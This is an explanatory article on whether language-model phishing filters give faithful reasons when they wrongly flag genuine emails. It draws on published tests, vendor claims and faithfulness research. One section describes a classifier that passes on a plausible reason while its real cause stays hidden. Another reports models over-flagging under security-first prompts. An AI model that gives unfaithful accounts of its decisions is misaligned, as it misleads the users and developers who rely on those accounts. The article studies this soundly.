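# Can a language model faithfully explain a false positive? Written reasons for wrongly flagged emails

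## A genuine email is flagged and a reason is given

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses by message as a bank, an employer or some other trusted party to get passwords, money or access. Email filters have long used lists of known bad senders, hand-written rules and statistical models trained on labelled examples to detect it. More recently, researchers and security companies have used large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides labelling an email, a language model can write a short reason for the label. When it wrongly labels a genuine email as phishing, it writes a reason for that too. It is an open question how often that reason gives the true cause of the mistake.

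In an invented example, a university sends its staff a genuine payroll notice through an outside payroll provider. The email has urgent wording, a link whose visible text differs from its destination, a request to confirm bank details and a bulk-mail footer. A language model assigns it a 0.81 probability of phishing. The filter's threshold is 0.5, so the verdict (the label the classifier gives an email) is phishing. Below the verdict, the recipient sees a reason: the message urges quick action, and its link does not lead where it appears to lead.

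Both remarks are true of the email, but they don't explain the flag. The footer caused it, and the same email without the footer would have reached the inbox. The recipient can't tell that the stated reason isn't the real one, because it would read the same if it were.

### How a language model labels an email

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each token it knows, which is a word or a piece of one, is to come next. A developer turns the model into a classifier by writing a prompt that contains instructions, the email, and a fixed format for the answer. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) used a typical prompt of this kind with three current models. They told each model to act as a phishing classification system, listed the details of an email, and asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation, each on its own line.

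A developer can get the probability of phishing in two ways. One is to read it off the model's own calculation. At the point where the label is due, the model has a raw score z for each candidate token, and a standard formula turns the scores for the two labels into a probability:

p(phishing) = exp(z_phishing) / (exp(z_phishing) + exp(z_genuine))

Equal scores give 0.5. In the payroll case, the score for "phishing" is about 1.45 higher than the score for "genuine", which gives 0.81. Since the email would pass without its footer, the footer must add at least 1.45 to that gap.

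The other way is to ask the model for its confidence, as Malik and colleagues did. The model writes its answer as text, and a script converts it to a probability of phishing. "Phishing" with confidence 0.95 becomes 0.95, and "legitimate" with confidence 0.95 becomes 0.05. Because the model generates this confidence as text, it need not match the probability that the formula gives.

Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024), in *APOLLO*, an early tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect phishing and write warnings about it, point out that a filter tuned to miss fewer phishing emails will stop more genuine ones. They also describe a common compromise in which emails in a "grey zone", for example between 60% and 95% probability of phishing, reach the user with a warning attached, and the user decides. The payroll notice, at 0.81, would fall in that zone, so the written reason would matter to the user's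 decision.

A false positive is a genuine email that the classifier labels phishing. The false positive rate is the share of all genuine emails labelled this way, and it can be high for a language model working alone. In *MultiPhishGuard*, Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025) tested a single GPT-4o classifier on 3,000 genuine emails and 979 phishing emails. It missed 0.61% of the phishing emails (about six) and flagged 20.47% of the genuine ones (about 614). Their own system, which splits the work among several specialised copies of the model, had a false positive rate of 2.73%.

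Newer models still flag genuine emails. In the test by Malik and colleagues, where about half of the 1,500 emails were phishing, none of the three language models reached a precision above 71.43%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing, so more than a quarter of the emails each model flagged were genuine. The test was unusual and hard because the models never received the body of the email, only a sender address, a subject line and a few summary fields such as an urgency score and a count of spelling errors. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) also reports that language models tend towards false alarms when they work as standalone classifiers.

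### The reason comes after the label

In the format that Malik and colleagues used, the model writes the label on the first line and the reason on the last. A language model writes from left to right, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so the label can affect the reason but the reason cannot change the label. A reason written after the verdict is fixed is a post-hoc explanation. It is also a self-explanation, the term that *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses for a language model's account of its own decision.

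The payroll reason is both a self-explanation and post-hoc, but an explanation can be one without the other. A developer can have the model reason before it gives its label, which produces a self-explanation that is not post-hoc. A second model can also give a post-hoc explanation of a verdict it played no part in.

APOLLO shows that a post-hoc reason can be only loosely connected to the verdict. Desolda and colleagues ran it with two prompts in sequence. The first produced a label, a probability, and three to five features that might point to danger or legitimacy. The second had the model pick the most relevant feature and write a warning of at most 50 words explaining what the feature is, why it is hazardous, and what could happen. For a user study, they needed warnings about particular features, so they changed the opening of the second prompt to tell the model that the email was suspicious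 because of a feature the researchers had chosen. They noted that the model might then invent things. The feature in such a warning was the researchers' choice, regardless of what had led the model to its label.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names the drivers of the verdict, which are the features of the input that caused it. Changing a driver would change the verdict or its probability. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

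The payroll reason is highly plausible. Fraudsters often use urgency, and a link that hides its destination is one of the four warning signs that Desolda and colleagues selected as useful to explain to users. But the reason is unfaithful because it leaves out the footer. A faithful reason would have been something like "this email has a bulk-mail footer", which most recipients would consider weak grounds for calling an email phishing. They would be right, but a faithful explanation only has to name what led to the verdict, not justify it. As Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong.

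The distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts their point that faithfulness comes in degrees. If the model had cited the footer along with the urgent wording, its reason would have been more faithful.

Studies of phishing classifiers have mostly not measured whether the stated reason is what caused the flag. Xue and colleagues scored their system's explanations for fluency, topic coherence and ease of reading. The score for ease of reading was 41, on a scale where higher means easier. The payroll reason would score the same on all three measures whether the footer or the link had caused the flag. Malik and colleagues collected a reason with every verdict but did not evaluate the reasons.

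The design of MultiPhishGuard also means that the stated reason can differ from the actual cause of the flag. Separate agents judge the text, the links and the technical data about the sender, and each writes its own rationale. The final score is a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights that the system sets separately for each email. Another agent then merges the rationales into one plain explanation. Its instructions require it to be truthful and forbid fabricated details, but they do not mention the weights. An agent that barely affected the score could therefore supply most of the explanation.

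### What the makers of email filters promise

Written reasons are now a commercial feature. In mid-2025, Microsoft Defender for Office 365, the company's email security service, began attaching them to the results administrators get when they submit an email for checking. *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability* (soumyamishra, 2025), the announcement on Microsoft's blog, promised explanations that "clarify why a message was categorized" as spam, phishing, bulk or clean. Microsoft's notice to customers, *MC1098943* (2025), lists the "key indicators used in the decision" among the things an explanation may include. Neither promise uses the word "faithful", but both amount to promises of faithfulness, because an indicator used in the decision is a driver.

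The blog post includes a sample reason for a malicious email. The sample lists a suspicious sender address and a subject line full of promotional language and emojis. It then adds a reassuring remark that the link leads to a login page, "which is a standard procedure for accessing internal resources". An administrator cannot tell whether the login page counted against the email, in its favour or not at all. The sample also gives no sign of which other observations produced the result.

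Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced that Microsoft had extended the idea with a grading system, built on language models, that gives "context-rich explanations" for the phishing emails customers report. Its results carry a note that AI-generated content may be incorrect and that readers should check it. This is sensible advice for statements about the email, such as where a link leads, but a customer cannot check by looking whether the link caused the verdict. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a copy of another Microsoft notice, describes a form on which administrators can dispute the result and the "reason behind result" separately.

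Microsoft also offers security teams an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report into real threats and false alarms. In its documentation, the company promises a "transparent rationale" in natural language, including the evidence used to reach each conclusion. Its boldest claim is in a blog post, where it writes that the agent's explanations let analysts quickly grasp "what led to the outcome".

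Cloudflare, an internet security company, uses separate models to label an email and to explain the label. Its detection models decide the label by examining sender reputation, authentication, links, content and behaviour. When an employee reports an email, a language model named Cloudy puts those models' outputs into plain words. According to Cloudflare's *How Cloudy translates complex security into human action* (2026), this step does not alter the original verdict and is meant to surface "the reasoning behind a detection". The summaries reached customers on Microsoft's Office 365 in May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Cloudy Summaries in PhishNet O365* (2026). They are post-hoc explanations but not self-explanations, because the model that writes them did not make the decision.

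Kumar, Blazier and Syme report in *Cloudy Summarizations of Email Detections* that Cloudflare's model, Cloudy, at first often made up details about messages. It had no way of knowing that Cloudflare calls one group of its detection models "Churchmouse", so it tried to explain the name through the idiom "poor as a church mouse". Cloudflare then restricted Cloudy to the company's own detection data and gave it background on the internal models. Kumar and colleagues say that made-up details are now minimal, but they give no figure. They single out the danger that a summary will call a malicious email clean and lead an analyst to release it. They do not discuss the less noticeable failure of giving the wrong reason for a false alarm.

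Access to real detection signals gives Cloudy a better basis for its explanations than a model that has only its own label, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. Cloudflare describes giving Cloudy the signals associated with a message, but does not mention including how much each one contributed to the label. For the payroll notice, such a system might receive accurate signals about both the link and the footer, then write about the link because links make better warnings, even if the footer contributed more to the label.

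The people who depend on the reason need different things from it. The recipient has to decide whether to trust the email, so she needs facts she can check, such as the link's true destination. A security analyst has to release or hold the message, and may also have to correct the filter. Microsoft's agent can store an analyst's feedback as a lesson for similar emails, but a lesson about links would not fix the problem with footers. The developer who wants to repair the model and the sender both need to know what actually caused the flag. If the payroll provider believes the stated reason, it will soften the wording and tidy up the link, and the filter will stop the notice again next month.

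## What a faithful explanation of a mistake would say

The payroll provider in the example would waste its effort because it mistook a true remark about its email for the cause of the flag. We can ask three questions about any stated reason: is it true of the email, did the feature it names cause the verdict, and would it, together with the rest of the evidence, justify calling the email phishing? We learn very little about the others from answering one.

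The table applies the questions to four reasons a model might give for flagging the payroll notice. The case is invented, and the footer caused the flag in every row.

| Reason given | True of the email? | Names the driver? | Warrants the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording is urgent and the link does not lead where it appears to | Yes | No | Perhaps, for someone who has only the email to go on |
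| The email has a bulk-mail footer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The email has a bulk-mail footer and asks for bank details | Yes | Yes, along with a feature that did not cause the flag | Perhaps, because of the bank details |
| The sender's address imitates the university's | No | No | It would if it were true |

The reason about the wording and the link is true and plausible, but it did not cause the verdict. It could still justify the verdict, even though the verdict is wrong, depending on what else the reader knows. A recipient who has only the email could reasonably suspect a message that hides its link and asks for bank details, but an administrator who knows that the university hired this provider would not.

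The footer reason is faithful but sounds absurd, because newsletters, receipts and payroll notices all have such footers. A recipient could do little with it, but a developer would learn where to start fixing the problem.

The made-up sender address is the easiest of the four to catch, since anyone can compare it with the email. But a false reason can still identify the feature that caused the flag. Suppose the model flagged the email because of the link, mistaking the provider's web address for an imitation of the university's. The reason "The link leads to a fake university site" would be false, but it would correctly identify the link as the cause and show how the model misread it.

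### The argument that no faithful explanation exists

There is a simple argument that a false positive can't have a faithful explanation. An explanation gives the reason for a verdict, but there is no good reason for a wrong verdict, so any reason the model gives must be invented.

The argument uses "reason" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to justify it and which guide her. An older entry in the same encyclopedia describes Galahad, who is doing something pointless that he wrongly believes will serve his indefensible ends. Nothing justifies what he is doing, but we can still explain it by citing his false beliefs and strange desires.

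The argument shifts from reasons that justify a verdict in its first step to reasons that explain it in its second. A language model may not have motives as Galahad does, but the reply doesn't need them, because something in the email caused the score of 0.81 and a faithful explanation names it. The first step is also too strong, because a wrong verdict can be justified when evidence is limited. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) requires that researchers can interpret a model's incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones".

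The argument is partly right, because if a model's actual reason for flagging an email is unconvincing, it can only give a convincing reason by giving a different one. If the footer caused the flag but people find the link a more convincing reason, a developer who trains the model on explanations that people rate highly will reward it for citing the link and penalise it for citing the footer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how this could happen in a classifier with two parts. A selector picks out a few words of a text, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. In their fictional example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. The system wrongly labels the review negative because "Iran" tends to appear in negative texts. If "Hawaii" replaced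 "Iran", the label would be positive. But the selector has learned to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which also labels the review negative. To the user, the mistake looks understandable.

They think this turns an innocent mistake into a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. "Lie" is a strong word for a classifier, which need not intend anything, but the user is still misled. To look for signs that real systems of this type could pass on hidden decisions, they also trained another classifier to predict a system's label from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 69.11% of the time for one system and 54.23% for another. This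 shows that the selection can carry information about the label that a reader would never notice, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

A plausible reason can also lead a developer to make the wrong fix. Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlighted words help a developer separate errors where the model used the wrong part of the input from errors where it used the right part but drew the wrong conclusion. The payroll error is of the first kind. A developer who relied on the stated reason would take it for the second and might collect more examples of harmless links.

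### Explanations that fit the label

Some researchers hold that an explanation should fit the label the model gave, even when the label is wrong. In *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) call an explanation faithful if it depends strongly on the label, so that the model could not have written it from the input alone. To encourage this, they hid the label during part of training and, when it was hidden, rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible about what to write.

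They then forced the model to explain each possible label for the same input, and counted how often all the explanations differed. They tested this on three datasets, covering common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained in the ordinary way to write a label and then an explanation gave a different explanation for every label in 72.6% of cases on average, compared with 88.7% for their full method. In one example, the model explained an incorrect label with incorrect reasoning. They considered this desirable, because the explanation was meant to show why the model had made that prediction.

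A model that flags the payroll notice and then describes it as a routine message from a known provider has not explained the flag. But an explanation can fit the label and still be unfaithful. A model might cite the link when told that the email is phishing and the standard footer when told that it is genuine. It would pass a test that checks whether explanations change with the label, although neither explanation identifies the footer as the cause of the flag. A model that can argue fluently for any label would do very well on such a test. Veerubhotla and colleagues themselves describe different explanations for different labels as only a necessary condition of faithfulness.

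### Why false positives are the informative case

A hypothetical explainer has no access to what drove the verdict. Given the email and the label "phishing", it cites whichever cue looks most suspicious. That cue might be what drove the verdict in, say, 80% of true positives (phishing emails correctly flagged) and 40% of false positives.

These rates are invented, but there is some reason to expect a gap. Phishing emails tend to contain the cues that both people and classifiers associate with phishing, so the most suspicious-looking cue will often be the one that caused the flag. When a filter flags a genuine email, the cause may more often be something unremarkable, such as a feature that happened to accompany phishing in the training data.

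A researcher who tested this explainer only on correct verdicts would find it right 80% of the time, and might conclude that the model's explanations are faithful. Adding a few false positives would barely lower that figure. In a test with 950 true positives and 50 false positives, the explainer would name the driver in 760 of the true positives and 20 of the false positives, or 78% of all cases.

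A second explainer, which does have some access to the drivers, names them in 85% of true positives and 70% of false positives (these figures are also invented). It differs from the first by 5 percentage points on true positives and 30 points on false positives. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher would need about 900 true positives or about 40 false positives per explainer to tell them apart.

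This hypothesis still has to be tested. It would fail if the filter flagged most false positives for their most suspicious-looking cues, because guessing would then work as well on them as on real phishing. A low score on false positives would be ambiguous, because the explainer might have no access to what caused the flag, or might have access but have learned to give more convincing reasons instead. A high score would be easier to interpret, as long as the explainer beat an outsider who was only guessing.

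Psychologists have compared people's explanations with an outsider's predictions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who explain their own judgements usually don't observe the cause, but infer a plausible one and report that. One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her intelligence, her flexibility, how sympathetic she would be and how much they liked her, then estimated how much each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, predicted each factor's influence from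 a short description of it.

On intelligence, the women's estimates had a correlation of .94 with the true effects, and the observers' predictions had a correlation of .98. People expect an academic record to affect a judgement of intelligence, so the women could have made accurate estimates without any insight into their own minds. On the other three ratings their estimates were very poor, with correlations of −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly.

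Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's would be. Their experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the correlations, because each correlation is calculated from the averages for only five factors, and a later reanalysis found evidence that the women had some access to their own reasons. The comparison with observers is still a sensible control, and by that standard a test on true positives is like asking the women only about intelligence.

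### Measuring the right thing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They conclude that researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also say researchers should not score explanations against human-written reference answers, since those reflect what the model ought to have done. An expert who marked the suspicious parts of the payroll notice would choose the link and the request for bank details, so scoring the model by its agreement with her would reward the unfaithful reason.

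They also warn against treating helpfulness as evidence of faithfulness. In another fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

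The evaluation of MultiPhishGuard by Xue and colleagues shows how easily other qualities stand in for faithfulness. Besides the reading-ease score of 41, its explanations had a perplexity of 25 and a topic coherence of 0.35. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are to a language model, and lower is better. Topic coherence measures how closely related in meaning they are. The reading-ease score depends only on the lengths of sentences and words:

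reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

When Xue and colleagues removed the agent that rewrites the explanations in plain language, perplexity rose to 33 and reading ease fell to 27. This is good evidence that the agent makes explanations easier to read, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

Xue and colleagues also compared the explanations with those of a cybersecurity expert. MultiPhishGuard scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that every word the expert used also appears in the system's text, and 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this kind of comparison. Because the expert reviewed only phishing emails, an explainer that always cited the most suspicious-looking cue might do well. Xue and colleagues say they used indirect measures because existing datasets contain no ground-truth explanations.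 That is a real obstacle, but an expert's account of why an email is suspicious cannot establish why a model flagged it.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it leaves something out, and for any method someone will eventually find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's reasoning. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and think it unproductive to keep rejecting methods because of such counterexamples. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, which may depend on the model, the task and the kind of input.

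This is a good argument for scoring an email filter's false positives separately. The hypothetical explainer that is right on 80% of true positives and 40% of false positives scores 78% overall, which would badly mislead anyone investigating a false alarm.

### Can faithfulness tests work on self-explanations?

In a 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They organize their objections around three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in existing tests.

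A single run of a language model is weak evidence, because the model can give different answers and different explanations when it runs twice on the same prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this variation in reply to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

Another assumption is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's output, so when an edit changes the verdict, the meaning of the edited text may have little to do with it. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate.

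The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the verdict changes. Language models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been deleted, apparently from what they learned in training. They may also refuse to answer when an edit makes the text unnatural, or pick up on hidden patterns in artificial text.

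These problems are serious for a careless test, but a researcher can largely address them by repeating runs, keeping the prompt fixed and making comparison edits. Suppose that deleting the payroll footer lowers the probability from 0.81 to below 0.5 on every run, while deleting other harmless lines of the same length barely changes it. General sensitivity to small edits would then be a poor explanation of the drop.

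If an explanation attributes a prediction to certain features and the prediction stays the same when a researcher masks them, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But the prediction can stay the same even when the masked features mattered, which they don't discuss. If the link and the footer had each been enough to trigger the flag, deleting only one would have changed nothing, and a researcher would have to delete both to see that they mattered.

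They propose also judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. They still want the explanations to be faithful, because in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That is right for anyone trying to prevent the next false alarm, but it seems too strong for the recipient of the payroll notice, since checking the link is worthwhile whatever caused the flag.

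## Why genuine emails get flagged

The payroll footer is only one kind of cause. A model may also flag a genuine email because the email really looks suspicious, because the prompt contains false information or a slanted instruction, or because the score happened to be just above the threshold. The model's explanation could easily include some of these causes but would probably never mention others.

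### How many flags are false alarms

In 2024, Desolda and colleagues tested APOLLO's classifier on 2,000 phishing and 2,000 genuine emails. Without any outside information about the links, its precision was 0.964 and its recall, the share of phishing emails it caught, was 0.985. The number of false positives follows from these figures:

true positives = 0.985 × 2,000 = 1,970

false positives = 1,970 × (1 / 0.964 − 1) ≈ 74

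The false positive rate was 3.7% (74 / 2,000). Adding the 30 missed phishing emails to the 74 false positives gives 104 errors, which matches the reported total.

That sounds low, but half the emails in the test were phishing. Suppose that only 1% of the emails reaching a filter are phishing. Out of 10,000 emails, the model would catch about 98 of the 100 phishing emails and flag about 366 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about 79% of its flags would be false alarms. If 10% of the emails were phishing, the figure would be 25%. The general formula, where π is the share of emails that are phishing and FPR is the false positive rate, is:

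share of flags that are false = FPR × (1 − π) / (FPR × (1 − π) + recall × π)

At 1%, the model would explain nearly four false alarms for every phishing email it caught, so most of the reasons people read would be for wrongly flagged emails.

False positive rates vary widely in more recent tests. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 fast, inexpensive models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 genuine emails, all written by a language model. Each model was tested with ten different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to some of these results and to those of Xue and colleagues, assuming 1% of emails are phishing.

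| Classifier | Source | False positive rate | Recall | Flags that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Desolda and colleagues | 3.7% | 98.5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Xue and colleagues | 20.47% | 99.39% | 95% |
| MultiPhishGuard | Xue and colleagues | 2.73% | 99.80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, best tuned prompt | Litvak | 2.0% | 93.4% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, best tuned prompt | Litvak | 5.0% | 96.7% | 84% |
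| Average of 11 models, cautious prompt | Litvak | 57% | 93% | 98% |

GPT-4o appears twice with very different false positive rates because a model's rate depends on the prompt and the genuine emails used to test it, and the two teams used different ones.

### Innocent emails that look suspicious

Some genuine emails share features with phishing emails. Companies send notices through outside providers and link to documents or meeting tools on other sites, so the domain in the link (the site's name) differs from the domain in the sender's address. One of Litvak's tuned prompts told the models to check whether the two matched. With this prompt, the models blocked 7.4% of the genuine emails whose domains matched and 54.0% of those whose domains differed.

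Only 16 of the 1,000 genuine emails had differing domains, so Litvak generated another 100 that did. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of these and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, although their false positive rates on the main set were 3.8% and 1.1%. The low rates in the table therefore depend partly on how few of the test emails linked to other domains.

A payroll notice from an outside provider is this kind of email. If the link had caused the flag, the model's stated reason would have been faithful. A model can easily state a cause like this because the link is visible in the email and phishing warnings often mention such links.

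A suspicious appearance doesn't explain every false positive, though. In the test by Xue and colleagues, GPT-4o working alone flagged 36.8% of a set of genuine emails chosen because they were hard to classify. It also flagged 22.67% of ordinary office emails from the energy company Enron, compared with 6.6% of the genuine emails in another public collection.

### Accidental patterns in the training data

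Researchers who train a classifier often take their genuine emails from one source and their phishing emails from another. They commonly pair emails from 158 Enron employees with a phishing collection built by the researcher Jose Nazario. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) says he built it from his personal inbox. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025), Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal trained several language models on 2,500 emails from each collection.

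The two halves of such a dataset differ in more than whether the emails are phishing. Enron's emails date from around the early 2000s, and the Nazario emails in this study date from 2015 to 2024. One half is largely the business correspondence of a single company, and the other is email that strangers sent to one man. The original formatting also differs. Kuikel and colleagues stripped out web formatting and special symbols, which removed some clues to an email's source, but they kept the sender field, where an Enron address could be enough to identify an email as genuine. Their best model reached 98.55% accuracy on validation emails from the same two sources, but we can't tell from that score alone how much it had learned about phishing and how much about Enron.

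In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same eight datasets, mostly from before 2010. When they retested common methods, classifiers did almost perfectly on the dataset they had trained on and worse on others. The drop could come from classifiers learning accidental patterns in their training data, or from real differences between the attacks in each dataset.

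Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*. They trained a simple statistical classifier, not a language model, on 53,973 emails that included some of Enron's. The classifier multiplies each word's coefficient by a measure of how prominent the word is in the email, then adds up the results. A positive total indicates phishing. The words "enron" (−5.42), "vince" (−4.87) and "houston" (−3.41) were among the strongest signs of a genuine email, but they come from Enron's correspondence and have nothing to do with whether an email is safe.

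Among the words that pointed to phishing, "remove" had a coefficient of 5.89. Old bulk emails often told readers how to remove themselves from a mailing list, so the classifier may have learned to associate phishing with bulk mail. "Med" and "medication" also ranked high, which suggests that many of the "phishing" emails were really spam. Pajola and colleagues found that datasets often label spam as phishing. *PhishSigma++* (2026) still counts 1,860 spam emails as malicious, although it acknowledges that its results are therefore not for phishing alone.

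An error like the one in the payroll example could easily arise this way. If "remove" appeared in the notice's footer with a prominence of 0.25 (an invented figure), it would add about 1.47 to the total, slightly more than the 1.45 the footer had to contribute. Developers can reduce the risk by correcting the labels and drawing emails from a mix of sources. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) relabelled a large collection of spam that had been labelled as phishing, and limited how many emails came from each source so that no single vocabulary would dominate.

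Language models can pick up similar patterns when developers train them further on emails. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to separate spam from genuine emails in three collections, including Enron's. For some of the model's mistakes, they estimated how much each word had contributed. They concluded that the model treated a formal, corporate style as a sign that an email was genuine and associated other styles with spam. Their examples are of spam that the model missed, such as a professional-looking newsletter. This association should also lead the model to flag genuine emails written in other styles, but they give no example of this, and they describe their manual analysis as a snapshot of one model.

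An email's language may also affect whether it gets flagged. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, translated 170 genuine emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of them in English (about 4 emails) and an average of 24.1% across the three translations (about 41). GPT-4o's rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. Machine translation may have contributed by adding awkward phrases that the models treated as warning signs.

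A faithful reason in these cases would be "this email uses the word 'remove'" or "this email is in Bangla". Both facts are visible in the email, so a model could write either sentence, but it probably wouldn't. Few people would give such a reason, and learning to associate a word with a label doesn't teach a model to report the association.

Some apparent false positives are errors in the labels. Bobe and colleagues found a "Nigerian prince" scam letter that one collection labeled genuine, so the model was marked wrong for calling it spam. They used their best model to look for more such errors and found 9,834 emails, 18% of those checked, where it confidently disagreed with the label. Some of these may be the model's own false alarms, so the count doesn't show how many labels were wrong. Anyone studying explanations of false positives has to check the labels first, or some of the supposed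 mistakes will be correct decisions with faithful and warranted reasons.

### False or missing information in the prompt

APOLLO can add the results of a link-scanning service to its prompt. Desolda and colleagues tested what would happen if those results were wrong. In the mildest version, they told the model that six scanners had rated the link in each genuine email as malicious, 21 had detected nothing and none had rated it harmless. For each phishing email, they told it that 22 scanners had rated the link harmless.

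Precision fell to 0.473 and recall was 0.898. The same calculation as before gives:

true positives = 0.898 × 2,000 = 1,796

false positives = 1,796 × (1 / 0.473 − 1) ≈ 2,001

Allowing for rounding, GPT-4o flagged all 2,000 genuine emails. The totals confirm this, since all 1,795 of its correct verdicts were on phishing emails. Stronger false reports had almost the same effect, with precision between 0.470 and 0.473.

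They also ran a neutral version in which 28 scanners had detected nothing for any link. Precision was then 0.997 and recall 0.901, which implies about five false positives. Both versions gave the location of the linked site's server, so only the scanner results differed. Changing those results raised the number of false positives from about five to about 2,000. Recall was almost the same whether the scanners called the phishing links harmless or had detected nothing, so false reassurance had hardly any effect.

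A faithful explanation would be "six scanners reported this link as malicious". The model could easily give this reason, since the scanner results were in its prompt. The reason would also justify the verdict to anyone who didn't know the reports were false. APOLLO listed features along with each label, but the researchers analysed only the labels and probabilities. They planted a known cause in about 2,000 false alarms but didn't check how many explanations named it.

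Missing information can also contribute. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid. It flagged 398 valid emails as phishing when it saw only the subject and body, and 215 when it also saw the sender, links and attachment names. The dataset may explain part of this improvement, because a language model had filled in many of these details under rules that gave phishing emails deceptive or invented domains and allowed valid emails real ones. Still, a faithful reason for some of these flags would have to mention missing information, such as "I could not see who sent this", and a model that has to list suspicious features is unlikely to include that.

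### Instructions to look for danger

Litvak's experiment used genuine emails designed to contain no urgent language and no requests for verification or passwords. The models flagged an average of 23% of them under a minimal prompt and 57% under one that put security first, so the security-first prompt caused many of the false alarms.

A faithful explanation would be "my instructions told me to be cautious, and this email was not reassuring enough". The instruction is in the prompt, so the model could cite it, but developers usually ask for features of the email, as APOLLO's prompt does. An explanation limited to those features would have to omit the instruction, even if the rest was honest. It may also include invented signs of phishing. When Litvak gave Gemini models only the links from emails, they flagged 33% of the genuine emails, and he reports that they identified signs of phishing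 in harmless links.

Listing warning signs in the prompt can also increase false positives. Hasan and colleagues tested three models on 180 genuine emails and 20 phishing emails, comparing a plain request to classify them with a prompt that listed five things to consider, including urgent tone, suspicious links and requests for sensitive information. With the list, precision fell from 0.760 to 0.583 for GPT-4o, from 0.842 to 0.684 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 0.714 to 0.343 for Grok-3. Combined with the recall figures, these results imply that false positives rose from about 6 to 12, from 3 to 9, and from 5 to 37, respectively. The numbers are small, but false positives rose for all three models. The list also supplies reasons for flagging an email, so a model that cites urgent wording may have based its decision on that wording or may just be repeating an item from the prompt.

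Prompts can reduce false alarms too. Litvak's tuned prompts lowered GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate by 79 percentage points compared with the security-first prompt. In a test by Xue and colleagues, asking GPT-4o for reasoning before the label lowered its rate by only three percentage points, to 17.47%.

### Thresholds and chance

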